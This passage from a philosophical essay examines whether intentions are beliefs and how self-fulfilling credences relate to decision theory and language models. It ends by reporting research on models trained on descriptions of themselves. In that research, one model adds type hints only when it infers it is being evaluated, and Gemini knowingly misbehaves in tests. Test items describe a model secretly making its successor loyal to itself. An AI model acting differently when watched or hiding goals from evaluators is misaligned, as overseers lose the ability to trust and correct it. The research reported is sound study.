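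Marušić and Schwenkler agree with Bratman that the norms of intention don't reduce to those of belief, so their strong cognitivism doesn't need Setiya's derivation. They think Bratman is a cognitivist without realising it, because he holds that a person's intentions and beliefs must together form a consistent picture of her future. What a person imagines doesn't have to be consistent with what she believes, because imagining something doesn't commit her to its truth. They conclude that if intentions do have to be consistent with beliefs, intentions must be judged by their truth, as beliefs are. This doesn't follow, because consistency can be required of something that isn't true or false. A shopping list, for example, is no use unless it is consistent with what the shop sells. Intentions may have to fit our beliefs simply because we have to carry them out in the world as it is.

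### Intending without believing

Davidson's counterexample is a man who tries to make ten legible carbon copies as he writes. He presses hard but doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If all ten copies are legible, he has made them intentionally, so it seems he intended to make ten copies without believing that he was making them.

Bratman gives two cases of intentions about the future. In one, a tree has fallen and someone intends to move it, though he isn't sure that he can. In the other, Bratman intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home. He knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and ride straight past, so he has no opinion about whether he will stop.

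One cognitivist reply is that these people intend only to try. The copier intends to press hard in the hope of making ten copies, and he has no doubt that he is doing that. Levy finds talk of trying out of place here, because the man may know from experience that he can make ten copies if he presses hard enough. This objection is weak, since people often try to do things that they know they can do. A bigger problem for the reply is that the goal of making ten copies controls how the man behaves. If he saw that the tenth sheet was blank, he would press harder. So he is in a state that is directed at ten copies and guides his hand much as an intention would, even though he doesn't believe that he will make them.

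Bratman himself says something similar about people who pursue two goals when they know they can reach only one. They intend to try for each, and a "guiding desire" directs each attempt. Hugh McCann objected that this adds too many states that are very like intentions, and a cognitivist who relies on trying is open to the same objection.

The bookshop case is harder to treat in this way. Holton, whom Levy quotes, remarks that nobody is besieging the shop, so there is no obstacle for Bratman to try to get past. And if Bratman forgets about the shop, he won't even try to stop there. His doubt about stopping is therefore also a doubt about trying to stop, so even if he intends only to try, he intends something without believing that he will do it.

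Marušić and Schwenkler prefer to say that most intentions have unstated conditions. They borrow a notation from Luca Ferrero, on which an intention to do φ has the form

intends to [PRE *P*₁, …, *P*ₘ] (φ IF *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ)

The *P*s are preconditions, which must hold for the person to be able to act. The *C*s are restrictive conditions, and if one of them fails, she will choose not to act. Suppose Petra intends to fly to Paris. An airline strike would prevent her from going, whereas if she caught flu she would decide to stay at home. So she intends to fly if there is no strike and she is well, and she believes that she will fly under those same conditions. Her doubts about strikes therefore don't show that she intends more than she believes. One piece of evidence offered for this analysis is that Petra won't book a hotel room she can't cancel if a strike is a serious possibility.

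This works well for the fallen tree, since a man can intend to move the tree if it isn't too heavy and believe that he will move it if it isn't too heavy. Marušić and Schwenkler treat the bookshop case the same way. On their view, Bratman intends to stop if his memory and attention don't fail, and he believes that he will stop if they don't.

But this threatens to make the belief trivial. If the condition rules out every way Bratman might fail, he believes only that he will stop unless something prevents him, and he could believe that about almost anything he is able to do. The analysis also describes forgetting in an odd way. Petra hasn't failed to do what she intended when she stays at home with flu, because she never intended to fly with flu, but Bratman clearly has failed when he forgets and rides past the shop. He also has reason to put a note on his handlebars before he sets off, which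 suggests that remembering is part of what he has to do, not a condition on whether he has to do it.

Levy reports that Setiya has suggested relaxing cognitivism to require only partial belief, so that someone who intends to do something need only be more confident that she will do it than she would otherwise have been. All three cases could satisfy this condition, but the weaker requirement undermines the argument from consistency. Hannah might start with a credence of 0.1 that she will spend Saturday afternoon painting and 0.1 that she will spend it at the lake. If each credence rises to 0.45, leaving 0.1 for everything else, her credences add up to 1 and are coherent, and she is more confident of each outcome than before. If intending required only that, nothing in her credences would explain why she shouldn't intend both.

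Holton accepts a version of this result. Someone who believes two things all-out should also believe both together, although philosophers disagree about whether this always holds. Partial beliefs needn't combine in this way, and Holton suggests that partial intentions needn't either. The man with the fallen tree might partly intend to move it himself and partly intend to pay someone else to do it. That seems a good description of him, since he is keeping his options open, but it doesn't seem right for Bratman, who has made up his mind about the bookshop and doubts only his memory.

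Clark explains the bookshop case differently, using Velleman's distinction between directive and receptive answers to a question. Maggie, a boxer, may ask herself whether she will go down in the third round. If she looks at her record against this opponent and concludes that she will, her answer is receptive, because she is trying to find out what will happen. If a gambler has offered her money to lose and she decides to take it, her answer is directive, because she is settling what will happen. Clark thinks Bratman's directive answer to whether he will stop at the bookshop is "yes" and his receptive answer is "I don't know". Intending requires only the directive answer, which is a belief because Bratman will have been wrong if he doesn't stop.

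This keeps the link between intending and believing but makes the belief strange. Bratman believes that he will stop at the bookshop, yet he can't sensibly tell a friend to wait for him there. If he rides past, most of us would say that he slipped up, not that he was mistaken about the future, especially if he had told us beforehand that he didn't know whether he would stop. The bookshop case remains the best counterexample to cognitivism. A cognitivist can handle it only by making the content of the belief very weak or by allowing a kind of belief that can coexist with not knowing what to expect.

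### Believing without intending

Cognitivists have the opposite problem with side effects like the wear on Hannah's shoes, which people expect to cause but don't intend. Petra, for example, knows that by flying she will contribute to global warming. Cognitivists must explain why her belief that she will fly is an intention but her belief that she will contribute to warming is not.

Marušić and Schwenkler distinguish the two beliefs by their grounds. Petra believes that she will fly to Paris because she sees doing so as worthwhile, and she believes that she will pollute because she has evidence that planes pollute. Bratman and Sarah Paul challenged this distinction because a careful person also weighs the pollution when she decides whether to fly. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that practical reasoning arranges actions as means and ends. Buying a ticket is part of that arrangement because Petra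 does it in order to fly, but the pollution is neither a means nor an end for her, even if she thought hard about it.

The difference shows in how Petra would respond to a surprise. If the flight sold out, she would look for another way to get to Paris, but if she learned that the plane ran on perfectly clean fuel, she wouldn't look for another way to pollute.

People can also foresee their own lapses. In an example of Clark's, an employee badly wants to tell off his boss but has no intention of doing so, because he needs the job. He knows he lacks self-control and concludes that sooner or later he will do it. He has the desire, he infers from it what he will do, and the desire will probably make his prediction come true. Clark argues that this would be enough for an intention on Grice's theory, yet the employee is only predicting what he will do.

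A belief can bring about what it predicts, with the believer's knowledge and approval, and still not be an intention. A patient might believe that she will recover because she is counting on that belief's placebo effect. On Clark's view, she is still trying to get the facts right, so her answer is receptive. Marušić and Schwenkler likewise say that their theory doesn't cover beliefs that come true merely because someone holds them. So if a language model answers in German because it has learned that Pangolin does, and this makes the information true, that isn't enough for an intention on either view.

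### One state or two

Strong and weak cognitivists still disagree about whether the intention and the belief are the same thing. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that to intend to do something is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. One of their arguments concerns how people answer questions about their own future. A friend asks Daniel whether he is going to a wedding, because she wants to share a hotel room. Although she is asking about a future event, Daniel considers whether he would enjoy the wedding, what it would cost and whether he ought to be there, rather than looking for evidence about his usual behaviour. The same reasoning produces both his intention and his answer, and the simplest explanation is that the intention and the belief his answer expresses are one state.

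Clark rejects identifying intention with belief for two reasons. The first is that beliefs can be false, but it sounds wrong to call an intention false because the person didn't carry it out. The second is an example of Paul's, based on Anna Karenina. Anna reflects on the harm her affair is doing, decides to end it, and tells herself that she will. But her passion for her lover and her loathing of her husband are so strong that she was never really going to. Clark thinks she believes that she will end the affair, and believes it directively, but doesn't intend to.

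Clark holds that an intention is a state of "being going to" do something, in the sense that someone was going to buy milk but forgot. Such a state counts as an intention only if a directive belief accompanies it, but the belief is not part of the state.

Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, answers both points. We don't call intentions false, but we do say that a person was mistaken in thinking she would do something. He also argues that Anna's belief is as weak as her intention. If a man says his friend is trustworthy but won't rely on him when something important is at stake, we conclude that he never firmly believed it. Anna is in the same position if she buys expensive tickets for a trip with her lover while telling herself the relationship is over.

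Schwenkler also challenges Clark with the case of someone who decides to drive to the beach, not knowing that the only bridge has been closed for months. She fully intends to go, but it is hard to say that she is going to go. Clark's two conditions also aren't sufficient as they stand. Suppose Maggie accepts the bribe and believes that she will go down in the third round, but won't have the nerve to take a fall. If she is also too poor a boxer to stay on her feet, then she is going to go down and has the directive belief that she will, but the belief and the fall are unrelated. Schwenkler repairs the account on Clark's behalf by requiring that the agent's thought about what she will do, and why, make it the case that she is going to do it.

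In his treatment of Anna, Schwenkler keeps intention identical to belief by counting a person's readiness to act as part of how strongly she believes something. A Humean will object that this makes a desire part of the belief. Clark avoids that objection, but on his view no belief is enough for an intention, because there must also be a state that disposes the person to act. If we think of belief as Clark does, a description that gave a language model only a belief could not give it an intention.

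### Conditions on being an intention

Cognitivists differ over the details, but their theories and replies suggest that a state is an intention only if it meets roughly these conditions:

1. It represents the agent's own action as her own. Hannah has to think "I will paint the kitchen", and it isn't enough for her to think that somebody called Hannah will.
2. It is a belief, or on Clark's view a belief accompanies it, so the agent is mistaken if she doesn't do the thing. Assuming or pretending that she will do it is not enough.
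3. It doesn't rest merely on evidence that the action will happen. For Marušić and Schwenkler it has to rest on what the agent sees in the action, which is why the employee's prediction about his boss is not an intention. Setiya is less strict, since he allows intentions that people form for no reason.
4. It helps to bring about the action by guiding what the agent does, including her choice of means. A belief that works only by making her anxious, as the insomniac's does, fails this condition. Clark would assign the guiding to the state that accompanies the belief.
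5. It is settled enough for the agent to plan around. She rules out options that conflict with it, and if she meets an obstacle she tends to look for another way or try harder, where someone who was only predicting would lower her estimate.

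## How a belief can be formed before there is evidence for it

Suppose Hannah spends Wednesday evening wondering whether to paint her kitchen on Saturday or go to the lake. At first she doesn't know which she will do. Five minutes later she has decided to paint, and if cognitivists are right, she now believes that she will. But she hasn't learned anything that makes painting more likely. She has only thought about how nice a lighter kitchen would be. If she had come to believe that Saturday would be sunny by thinking about how nice sunshine would be, we would call that wishful thinking.

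The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Grice objected to this view in 1971. He complained that if an intention is a belief that helps produce the action, deciding is "a case of licensed wishful thinking". His own theory avoids the problem because the agent infers the belief from a will that is already settled, but cognitivists who want the belief to help produce the action can't say that. Clark has to answer the objection too, because he thinks an intention is accompanied by a belief that the agent doesn't infer from evidence.

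### Epistemic freedom

Velleman accepts that Hannah has no evidence beforehand and argues that she doesn't need any. On his theory, she wants to know what she is doing, so she tends to do what she expects to do. If she knows this about herself, then at nine o'clock she knows that she would paint if she believed she would paint, and that she would go to the lake if she believed that instead. The two beliefs are incompatible, but she can adopt either one without risk of being wrong. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. She has no such freedom about the weather, because believing it will be sunny doesn't make it sunny.

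Hannah also has evidence as soon as she believes that she will paint, because she can then take into account that she believes it and that her beliefs of this kind come true. Harman made a similar point in 1976. On both accounts, a person may form a belief without prior evidence if she knows that it will be true and that she will have enough evidence for it once she has formed it.

Velleman thinks this freedom survives even conclusive evidence about what will happen. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) discusses a case Velleman adapted from Anscombe, in which a doctor announces where a nurse will take a patient and the nurse treats the announcement as an instruction. The doctor may have overwhelming evidence that the nurse will go to the operating theatre, perhaps because he knows what he is about to say. But he would still be right if he said that the nurse would go to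 the X-ray room instead.

Velleman uses this to explain why people feel free when they deliberate. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, describes Velleman's distinction between two ways the future can be open. It is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't necessitate one outcome. It is epistemically open if they don't necessitate one way of describing the future correctly. Velleman thinks we have epistemic openness and mistake it for causal openness.

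Fernandes objects that being justified in a belief once one has it is different from being justified in forming it. What Hannah may believe at nine o'clock depends on the evidence she has then, not on the evidence she would have if she believed something else. In a variant of an example by Rae Langton, a boy called Carlo has noticed that he always gets the present he expects from Santa. His mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Carlo would be right whether he believed that he will get a toy bear or some other toy, but he seems to have no justification for believing that he will get the bear. Fernandes thinks he would have none even if he found out what his mother was doing.

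This last claim is doubtful. If Carlo knows that his mother will buy whatever he settles on, he may be choosing his present, much as Velleman's diner chooses her lunch. Whether the example counts against Velleman depends on whether Carlo is choosing or guessing, and we can't tell which from the fact that his belief would be self-fulfilling.

Another of Fernandes's examples is harder to answer. Raamy is so stubborn about doing what he expects to do that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he believed he would. He knows this about himself, but he is so frightened of crocodiles that he can't form the belief. He seems to satisfy Velleman's condition for epistemic freedom, yet he doesn't feel free to swim. Velleman could add that the person must be able to form the belief, but then he is relying on an ability to believe at will, which makes the appeal to epistemic freedom look redundant.

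Antill (2016) points out in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* that if Hannah will be right whatever she believes, the aim of being right gives her no reason to believe she will paint rather than go to the lake. Epistemic freedom may explain why her belief isn't a mistake, but not why she has that belief instead of the other.

### Knowing how, and making something true

Setiya rejects Velleman's reply because it seems to permit too much. Suppose someone at the edge of a chasm has no evidence that he can leap across it, but knows that believing he can would ensure that he succeeds. Harman's and Velleman's condition allows him to believe that he will get across, which looks more like an act of faith than an ordinary decision. Setiya therefore keeps the general rule that beliefs need prior evidence and makes an exception for some intentions, such as intentions to do things the agent knows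 how to do. Unlike the man at the chasm, who doesn't know how to leap across it, Hannah knows how to paint a kitchen, which is why we can give her the credit if her belief that she will paint turns out true.

Know-how does seem to mark a difference between the two cases, but it shows only that Hannah can paint, not that she will. She also knows how to spend a day at the lake, so the exception covers both beliefs equally and leaves Antill's gap open. And people often know how to do things that they have good reason to think they won't do. Bratman, for example, knows how to stop at a bookshop but is unsure whether he will remember to.

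Sarah Paul criticised Setiya's proposal in *Intention, Belief, and Wishful Thinking* (2009). Her own view is closer to Grice's. A person knows what she is doing because she knows what she has decided to do and can infer the rest, perhaps using beliefs about how effective she is. On this view, Hannah's skill with a roller is part of her evidence, so no exception to the rule is needed. The view also explains why she ought to be less confident if she has abandoned her last three attempts at decorating. But it requires her decision to exist before the belief, so the decision can't consist in the belief. It also makes her knowledge of her own plans more like the knowledge a friend could have, which is what Anscombe wanted to deny.

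Marušić and Schwenkler question the assumption that every belief needs evidence. They borrow Velleman's distinction between accepting something so as to reflect the truth and accepting it so as to create the truth. Both count as believing because both commit a person to the thing's being true, but only the first requires evidence about what is going to happen anyway. Hannah's belief that she will paint is meant to create a truth, and it is supported by whatever makes painting seem worthwhile. This fills Antill's gap by explaining why she believes that she will paint and not that she will go to the lake. Her belief about sunshine gets no such support, because the weather isn't up to her.

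It matters that what Hannah finds worthwhile is painting, not believing that she will paint. Marušić and Schwenkler deny that the benefits of having a belief are a reason to have it. On their view, if the thought that the weekend will go well cheers someone up, that is no reason for her to believe it. Antill makes the same distinction, calling reasons that show something good about having a belief "pragmatic" and reasons that show something good about what is believed "optimistic". He holds that when a belief is self-fulfilling, people ought to believe whatever would be best if true, and he doesn't limit this to beliefs about their own actions. If pupils live up to their teacher's expectations, for example, he thinks she ought to believe that they will do well.

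The obvious difficulty is saying when something is up to a person. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that when an action is up to someone, evidence about what will happen anyway can't settle whether she will do it. They say that treating the question as one of prediction is what Sartre called bad faith. But suppose Hannah has resolved ten times to go swimming before work and has gone once. A friend who knew this could reasonably put the chance that she goes tomorrow at about one in ten. If Hannah can reasonably believe that she will go, because swimming is worthwhile and it is up to her, then she and her friend can reasonably expect opposite things from the same evidence. This is easier to accept if her belief actually changes the odds.

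### Credences that make themselves accurate

Let *p* be Hannah's credence, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, that she will swim tomorrow. Let *f*(*p*) be the chance that she swims if that is her credence. Then her credence will be accurate, once she holds it, if

*f*(*p*) = *p*

A credence like this is called a fixed point of *f*. For most subjects *f* is flat. If the chance of rain is 0.3, it stays at 0.3 whatever Hannah thinks, so 0.3 is the only fixed point and she can find it by checking the forecast.

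With swimming, though, her confidence affects what she does this evening. Suppose that at a credence of 0.3 or less she doesn't bother to pack her bag or set an early alarm, and the chance that she goes is 0.1. At 0.7 or more she does both, and the chance is 0.9. In between, the chance rises steadily with her credence, according to the formula

*f*(*p*) = 2*p* − 0.5

There are now three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Hannah would be accurate at any of them and inaccurate everywhere else.

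If she starts at 0.6, the chance that she goes is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, so her credence is slightly too low. If she raises it to 0.7, the chance becomes 0.9 and she has to raise it again. At 0.9 she can stop, because the chance stays at 0.9. If she starts at 0.4, the same process takes her down to 0.3 and then to 0.1. So 0.1 and 0.9 attract nearby credences, while 0.5 repels them. In general, a fixed point attracts if the slope of *f* there is between −1 and 1, and repels if the slope is steeper. Here the slope is 2 at 0.5 and zero at 0.1 and 0.9.

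A person has epistemic freedom when *f* has more than one fixed point. This freedom needn't extend to certainty. If Hannah were certain that she would swim, she would be overconfident, since *f*(1) = 0.9. Antill reserves "self-fulfilling" for beliefs that are enough to make themselves true, and would call Hannah's belief only partially self-fulfilling. He also requires that the believed event happen because of the belief. Hannah's friend knows her well, so his credence might match her behaviour very closely, but it has no effect on whether she swims. So *f* has to describe the effect of a credence, not just a correlation.

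Some versions of *f* leave Hannah no choice between accurate credences. If confidence made her complacent, so that *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, the only fixed point would be 0.5. If she were contrary enough to swim exactly when her credence was below 0.5, there would be no fixed point, and she would be wrong whatever she thought. A continuous *f* always has at least one fixed point. For other versions of *f*, every credence is a fixed point. Hilary Greaves imagines a man at a chasm whose chance of leaping across always equals his credence that he will succeed. Any credence he had would be accurate, so aiming for accuracy doesn't help him choose one.

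The way programs sample text from language models has the same structure. The illustration that follows is the author's own. Suppose there are only two possible replies to a prompt, "yes" and "no", each one token long, and the network gives "yes" a probability of *p*. The sampling program has a setting called the temperature, *T*, which changes the probabilities before the program draws a token. If *k* = 1/*T*, the chance that it draws "yes" is

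*f*(*p*) = *pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

At a temperature of 1 this is *p*, so every *p* is a fixed point. At a temperature of 0.5, *k* is 2, and a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. The only fixed points are now 0, 0.5 and 1, and probabilities near 0.5 move away from it. The probability doesn't change further during the conversation, because the weights don't change. But if developers kept retraining the network to predict its own replies, 0.6 would become 0.69, then about 0.84, then about 0.96, and the model would soon answer "yes" nearly every time.

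Running at temperature 1 does not by itself give a model epistemic freedom. The sampling program guarantees that *f*(*p*) = *p*, even for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. A trained model would also compute its 0.6 probability for "yes" in the same way if the text were a transcript of two strangers talking. A token probability by itself is not a belief about oneself. To have such a belief, the model would need to represent itself as the one who is going to say "yes", and the belief would be self-fulfilling only if this representation made "yes" more likely.

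### The same idea in AI theory

Researchers who study idealised AI agents came to self-fulfilling beliefs through decision theory. A decision theory usually starts with an agent's beliefs and a list of available actions, and specifies which action the agent should choose. Abram Demski's *FixDT* doesn't use a list of actions. (The name is short for "fixed-point decision theory" and comes from Scott Garrabrant.) The agent starts with a function *b*, which takes any set of probabilities the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities that would be correct if the agent adopted them. This is what *f* did for Hannah, but *b* covers everything the agent has a credence about.

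The agent must then settle on probabilities for which *b*(*p*) = *p* (the epistemic constraint). If there are several, it must choose the ones with the highest expected utility (the instrumental constraint). The first constraint leaves Hannah with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and if she is better off swimming, the second requires her to choose 0.9.

Demski considers a robot with a motor that responds directly to the robot's credence that the motor will turn on. If there is one fixed point with the motor on and another with it off, the robot chooses what the motor does by choosing a credence. So actions are just the parts of the world that respond to what the agent expects, and they don't have to be a special category. This is very close to Velleman's picture, except that Velleman explains the connection between expectation and action by a wish for self-knowledge, while *FixDT* assumes it.

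Demski is pessimistic about whether an agent could learn what it controls in this way. An agent can't observe chances, only what happens at the credence it actually holds. If Hannah's credence is 0.1 and she thinks no higher credence would be stable, she will rarely swim, as she expects, and she will observe nothing to suggest that 0.9 was also possible. Fixed points that attract are easier to learn, because once her credence gets close to 0.9, the results will push it closer. If a motor exactly copied the robot's credence, every credence would be a fixed point but none would attract, so Demski thinks the robot would have trouble learning to use it. The sampling program at temperature 1 is like that motor.

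Richard Ngo has built on this idea in a model of agents as webs of beliefs. He treats an action as a belief that some actuator makes true. For example, a person's nervous system moves her arm when she believes she will move it. He then asks what a goal is. According to active inference, a theory of the mind, goals are themselves beliefs, held at an artificially high credence. Ngo tests this answer with the example of someone who has a race next month.

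| Credence that she will | At first | With winning as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| win if she trains | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| win if she doesn't train | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| train | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| win | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The first column is consistent, because 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.12. The runner then adopts winning as a goal, which means raising her credence in winning to 0.28. If she doesn't change her mind about how much training helps, she can only become consistent again by raising her credence in training to 0.75, since 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.28. Her credence in training is self-fulfilling, so she is now much more likely to train.

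Ngo has two objections to this. The first is that if she wants to win and nothing else is at stake, she should be certain to train. There is nothing special about 0.75. Ngo attributes it to her initial credence in training, but with the first two rows held fixed, it follows from the choice of 0.28 alone. The second is that the goal may be set too high. Training can't raise her chance of winning above 0.36, so if she fixed her credence in winning at 0.5, she would have to change something else to be consistent, such as her estimate of how much training helps.

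That would be wishful thinking in the ordinary sense. It differs from deciding because the runner becomes more likely to train as she grows more confident that she will, whereas growing more confident that training works doesn't make it work any better.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), a post by one of Ngo's mentees, applies these ideas to language models. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true if the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because the predictor has learned that this comes true whenever it believes it. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and whose truth depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal, because it doesn't depend on what the predictor does, and neither is "I will freeze", because the predictor considers it improbable.

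Expecting to be hydrated also makes hydration more likely, so the simple definition would count that expectation as an action too. The post deals with this by counting as actions only the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that contains everything the predictor has learned about its actuator. It also concedes that the definition of a goal leaves out long-term ambitions. Someone who has just taken up a sport may aim for an Olympic medal while thinking she is very unlikely to win one.

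The examples that were problems for cognitivists are also problems for these definitions. Hannah expects to wear down her shoes by walking home, and because this depends on her walking, the definitions count it as one of her goals. The insomniac's belief that he will stay awake makes him more likely to do so. Whether staying awake counts as an action depends on what we allow as an actuator, which *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* doesn't specify. The definitions seem to cover what a predictor influences through its beliefs, including much that it doesn't intend.

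### What selects among the fixed points

When a person or a model could accurately hold any of several credences about what it will do, something has to determine which one it adopts. In *FixDT*, the agent compares these credences, called fixed points, and adopts the one with the highest utility. This resembles Marušić and Schwenkler's account of deciding in light of what seems worthwhile. But it requires the agent to find all the fixed points first, and it keeps what the agent values separate from what it believes. A Humean would say that the utility function is a desire.

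To avoid the comparison, Ngo suggests that an agent has "drives", forces that pull some of its credences upwards, while evidence holds others in place. A drive that pulls on the runner's credence in winning will hardly affect her estimate of how much training helps, because she has evidence about that. But her credence that she will train is free to move, since any value would make itself accurate, so even a weak drive can eventually bring it close to 1. Ngo thinks we might define a fully rational agent as one whose drives are vanishingly weak compared with its evidence.

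This works less well for Hannah. If a weak drive lifts her credence in swimming from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance that she goes is still 0.1, and the evidence brings her credence back down. It has to pass 0.5 before the evidence starts to raise it. Ngo worries that a web of beliefs could get stuck in a poor equilibrium, and this is a simple case. A drive strong enough to get her past 0.5 would also be strong enough to distort some of her other beliefs.

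Evidence about past conduct can also determine which self-fulfilling belief a person forms. Hannah may set her credence that she will swim at 0.1 if she has swum on one of the last ten mornings, or at 0.9 if she has swum on nine, and she will be right in either case. But her record is partly the result of what she expected on those mornings, so the evidence tends to confirm whatever she used to think. *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of self-confidence. People who think they are competent work at improving and become more competent, while people who think they are incompetent don't try.

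Evidence can also lead to a bad fixed point. Demski imagines a news network whose reports about failing banks help cause bank runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the number of runs keeps rising. The executives could tell them to report 10% less than they expect. But then the forecasts would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers might learn to add the 10% back.

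The closest human parallel to training a model on descriptions of itself is probably another of Fernandes's examples. Tamsin is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Her partner tells her that she will go to bed, and she believes him. Because she likes to do what she expects to do, she goes to bed, although she would otherwise have stayed up. Her belief is self-fulfilling, but she formed it on the evidence of what her partner told her. Fernandes uses the case to argue that epistemic freedom isn't special to decisions.

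*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* treats language models rather like Tamsin. On its account, a model has no utility function and produces whatever continuation best fits its situation. The post's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised that a test was artificial and behaved badly anyway. In one such case, its reasoning included the words "This perfectly fits the scenario." That is suggestive, but a model whose goal was to give the testers what they seemed to expect could have reasoned the same way.

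If Hannah's credence is 0.9 because of her record, Marušić and Schwenkler would say she is predicting that she will swim, even if the prediction causes her to go to the pool. Setiya would say her belief could still be an intention, as long as it guides her when she packs her bag and sets the alarm. The Pangolin sentences resemble the remark by Tamsin's partner because they give no reason to think that answering in German would be worthwhile.

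## Experiments in which models act as they have been described

Tamsin went to bed because her partner told her that she would. Researchers use declarative training to find out whether a description can have the same effect on a language model. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers pick a behaviour that the model doesn't normally show, such as answering English questions in German.
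2. They produce a large number of texts, usually with the help of another language model, stating that a certain assistant behaves this way.
3. They leave out every example of the behaviour. "Pangolin answers in German" can go in, but a German answer from Pangolin can't.
4. They train the network to predict these texts token by token, as in pretraining.
5. They give the model a prompt that calls for the behaviour without mentioning it, and count how often the behaviour appears. They compare the result with that of a model that never had the texts.

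The fourth step trains the network to produce English sentences about Pangolin, not to write German. A network that learned only to repeat those sentences would do perfectly in training and still answer in English.

### Pangolin and six other chatbots

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They trained GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, on descriptions of all seven. They then asked it 100 questions per chatbot, with a prompt that named the chatbot but not its task. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

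The first attempt, which trained the model on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot, failed. The model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they used 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. They also tried adding examples of three other chatbots at work, in case the model first had to learn that chatbots behave as described. Training on paraphrases raised the score above the untrained model's even without these examples, which didn't help unless the descriptions were paraphrased.

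The 17% is an average over seven tasks. A model that always did one task and never did the other six would score 14%, so the average is a poor guide to how reliably Pangolin spoke German.

Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1 families. Even the smallest models learned to state a chatbot's task almost perfectly when the question used unfamiliar wording, but they improved much less at carrying it out. Lack of skill explains part of this gap, because small models also do worse when the prompt spells out the task. Still, a model can evidently be able to report a description without acting on it.

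In a harder version, some texts stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others stated that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best average score was 9%, but with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the Pangolin questions in German.

The clearest evidence about cause comes from an experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Berglund and colleagues had a small LLaMA model write film reviews in response to an English prompt that mentioned Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for being positive and 10 points for being in German. Some copies of the model had trained on the descriptions of Pangolin, and control copies had trained on the same material without them. After 500 steps, the first group wrote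 in German 88% of the time. The control group never learned to write in German, and its reviews only became more positive.

The descriptions made German likely enough for the model to try it occasionally, and rewarding those answers made them more frequent. Afterwards the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. By then, answering in German was more like a habit and no longer depended on what the model had learned about Pangolin.

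These experiments show that the descriptions caused the German answers. But the state behind the answers could still be just an association between a name and a language or, for Latent's assistant, two associations in sequence.

A later experiment is harder to explain with a simple link. Marks and colleagues describe work by Hua and others (2025), who trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents about itself. According to the documents, it adds type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) to its Python code only during evaluation. After training, the model added type hints when the prompt stated that it was being evaluated or allowed it to infer this. To follow such a description, a model has to recognize its circumstances as well as its name.

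### Text about AI in general

Pretraining data already contains much text about AI, including science fiction and research papers about machines that deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text makes models misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or seeking power.

The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text per model. The baseline model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI and repeated some of the remaining text to replace it. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI took a misaligned action in one model's documents and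 an aligned action in the other's. The documents looked like news articles, research papers, textbook chapters or film plots, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its own successor, and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight formats and swapped the order of the options, because small models often favour whichever comes first. They drew 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts, and generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and they generated no documents for these.

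The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. It includes two extra models trained on the synthetic documents only in a final billion tokens of training. The last column shows results on the article questions after post-training, with the models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Change to the training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | After post-training |
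|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Text about aligned AI had a very large effect, which extended to the textbook questions. Because the models had the same design but different training text, the text is almost certainly the cause. But Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

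The effect of text about misaligned AI is less clear. The rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51%, but this might only mean that the model was closer to guessing, which would produce a rate of 50%. The same kind of text at the end of training raised the rate to 74%, which guessing can't explain.

All the models then went through the same post-training, and those trained on aligned text kept their advantage. Oddly, the model trained on misaligned text throughout pretraining now did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for post-training to target. The model that got misaligned text only late still did worse than the baseline.

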